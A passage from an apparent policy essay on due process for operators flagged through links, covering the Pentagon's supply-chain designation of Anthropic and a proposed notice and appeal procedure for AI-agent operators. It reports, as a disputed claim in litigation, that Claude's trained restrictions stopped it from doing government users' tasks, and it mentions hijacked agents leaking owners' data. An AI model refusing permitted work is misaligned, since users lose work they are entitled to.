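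The second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate information technology. It normally requires notice before an exclusion, but lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Anthropic's exclusion 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority found that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object.

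The majority also thought the Pentagon had good grounds. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas had left officials unsure that Claude would work when they needed it. Lin gave both points much less weight. In her account, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved a commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had confirmed before the designation that it had no objection to the overseas operation.

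The judges in the appeal also disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority held that a company's motive doesn't matter, while Judge Henderson argued in dissent that Congress was worried about deliberate, deceptive sabotage. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, has reason to worry, because under the majority's reading a supplier could be labeled a supply-chain risk for openly enforcing limits written into its contract.

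The Pentagon can decline to buy an AI model without using a label to warn everyone else off the company that makes it. It may have good reason to decline, because a model that refuses an order in combat could get people killed, and even Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

For now, the two rulings coexist because they concern different laws. Lin ruled against the designation under the first law and against the ban on contractors' other dealings. The appeals court's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain under the second. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues, among other things, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case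 Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, since they leave out the cases the court declined to reconsider.

### How the label reached other companies

Suppose a company writes software for the army and uses Claude to answer emails from its civilian customers. Under either law, the Pentagon could at most keep Claude out of the army work. Under Hegseth's announcement, the company would have had to stop using Claude for the emails too, or give up its military contracts. Using Claude for the emails posed no risk to the army, so the company would have lost business only because of whom it dealt with.

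The government later conceded in court that no law authorised this part of the announcement, but the threat had an effect before any judge ruled. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, several law firms warned clients that it might be best to reconsider their ties with Anthropic. Willkie wrote in one such alert, *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that it could not rule out the Pentagon threatening to designate companies that kept dealing with Anthropic, even outside government work. If the Pentagon had designated those companies, the label would have spread a second hop, to businesses that dealt with Anthropic's customers.

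Those customers had no hearing of their own. Anthropic could sue over its designation, but a small contractor that had built its product on Claude could only wait for the result or switch models. Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, filed in support of Anthropic, points out that the law the appeals court applied does not let agencies exclude a supplier solely because of foreign ownership. That rule protects suppliers from being judged by one kind of link, but the law has no similar rule for a supplier's customers.

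### A procedure for the florist

An operator flagged because of a link needs a faster and cheaper version of these protections. The details below are proposals, because nobody has tested a full procedure of this kind on operators of AI agents. Most of them come from the laws and cases above.

The payment service would begin by limiting the florist's account, not closing it, and sending him a notice on the same day. It might read:

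> From today, 3 March, you can have no more than $200 in unsettled payments. You pay your bills from a bank account that a business we closed for fraud also used. Without this link, your account would have no limit. If you do not control the bank account, you can send a letter from whoever does, or recent invoices. A member of staff will decide by 13 March.

The notice describes the link and the evidence that would help the florist, but it doesn't identify the fraudster, who has a right to privacy and may turn out to be innocent. Trying to write such a notice also helps a service see which links it shouldn't act on. A notice to the travel agency would have to explain that the agency's supplier also served a thief, and then ask for evidence to the contrary. No such evidence exists, because the link is true but has nothing to do with the agency. If a service can't describe any evidence that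 would change its decision, it shouldn't use that link to restrict anyone.

The deadline matters because a limit that lasts long enough can cost as much as a refusal. Suppose the $200 limit costs the florist $40 a day in lost orders. A ten-day review would cost him $400, but a 125-day review would cost him $5,000, as much as an outright refusal in the earlier examples. The limit should therefore end on the deadline unless the reviewer has found evidence about the florist's own conduct or evidence that he and the fraudster are under common control. This follows the Ombudsperson's default, under which a name comes off the list unless the people who want to keep it there can agree to do so.

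If the service decides against him, he should be able to appeal to someone outside it who can see the original records and order a correction. A reviewer who can see only the score, or who can only recommend a correction, won't help much when many payment services consult the registry. The reviewer must also be able to examine the seed, because if the supposed fraudster was cleared last month, the florist shouldn't have to prove anything about his accountant.

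When an operator wins an appeal, the registry should send the correction to everyone who received the score. The GDPR already requires companies to pass on corrections of personal data to each recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To do this, the registry must log who looked up each operator. It also has to recalculate the scores of the florist's neighbours, including the wedding planner's.

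### The cost of telling people

A notice also warns real fraudsters. A fraudster who learns that the service has flagged his bank account will open another, and may move his money before anyone can freeze it. In some cases the law forbids a warning, for example by barring banks in the United States and Europe from telling customers that they have been reported to the authorities for suspected money laundering.

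These reasons justify delaying some notices, but they are weak grounds for never sending them. A fraudster whose payments have stopped already knows something is wrong, so a limit that stays unexplained for long leaves only innocent operators uninformed. When the service can't disclose a reason, the outside reviewer could immediately read the full file and check whether the secrecy is justified. The service would then have to send the notice on a fixed date unless the reviewer agreed to a further delay.

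The other objection is cost. In the earlier example, the rule flagged 32,850 of the registry's million agents. If a review costs $100, checking every flagged agent would cost about $3.3 million. But these agents belonged to only about 10,000 operators, and the florist needs only one review for all his agents. Reviewing operators would cost about $1 million, or about $333 for each of the 3,000 harmful agents in the group. If stopping a harmful agent isn't worth $333 to the registry, it is hard to see how the registry could justify the losses that the same flags impose on honest operators.

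Fraudsters could also flood the system with appeals, perhaps written by their agents. A fee, refunded to anyone who wins, would discourage this, but it should be low enough for a new business to pay. The registry could combine all appeals about the same link. If 42 of the accountant's clients object to the shared bank account, one letter from the accountant may settle most of their cases.

### Acting before a hearing

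Sometimes the service has to act before it gives notice. Lin accepted that the government can freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because the group would otherwise move it. An agent that is forwarding its owner's private data to other agents, or a thief who has stolen the key to a purchasing agent, can do a lot of damage before the operator reads a notice.

In each of these cases, harm is likely within hours or days and would be hard to undo, and the evidence concerns the agent's own behaviour or who controls it. A link alone should rarely be enough. A shared supplier, host or model, for example, doesn't show who is giving the orders. One exception is a new account that shares an owner with an agent that is currently stealing money, since the thief may be switching accounts.

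An emergency hold should stop only the dangerous actions. If an agent is hijacked, for example, the service could block its purchases while letting its owner receive payments and download her records. The service should tell her about the hold immediately, unless the warning would help the hijacker, and a person should review the hold within a day or two.

Whoever orders the hold should also have to explain what would have gone wrong during a short delay. The Pentagon's case for urgency was harder to accept because Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. That requirement may have been sensible, since the military could not replace the software overnight. But if the Pentagon could safely keep using Claude during the transition, it could probably have taken a week of that time to hear Anthropic's answer.
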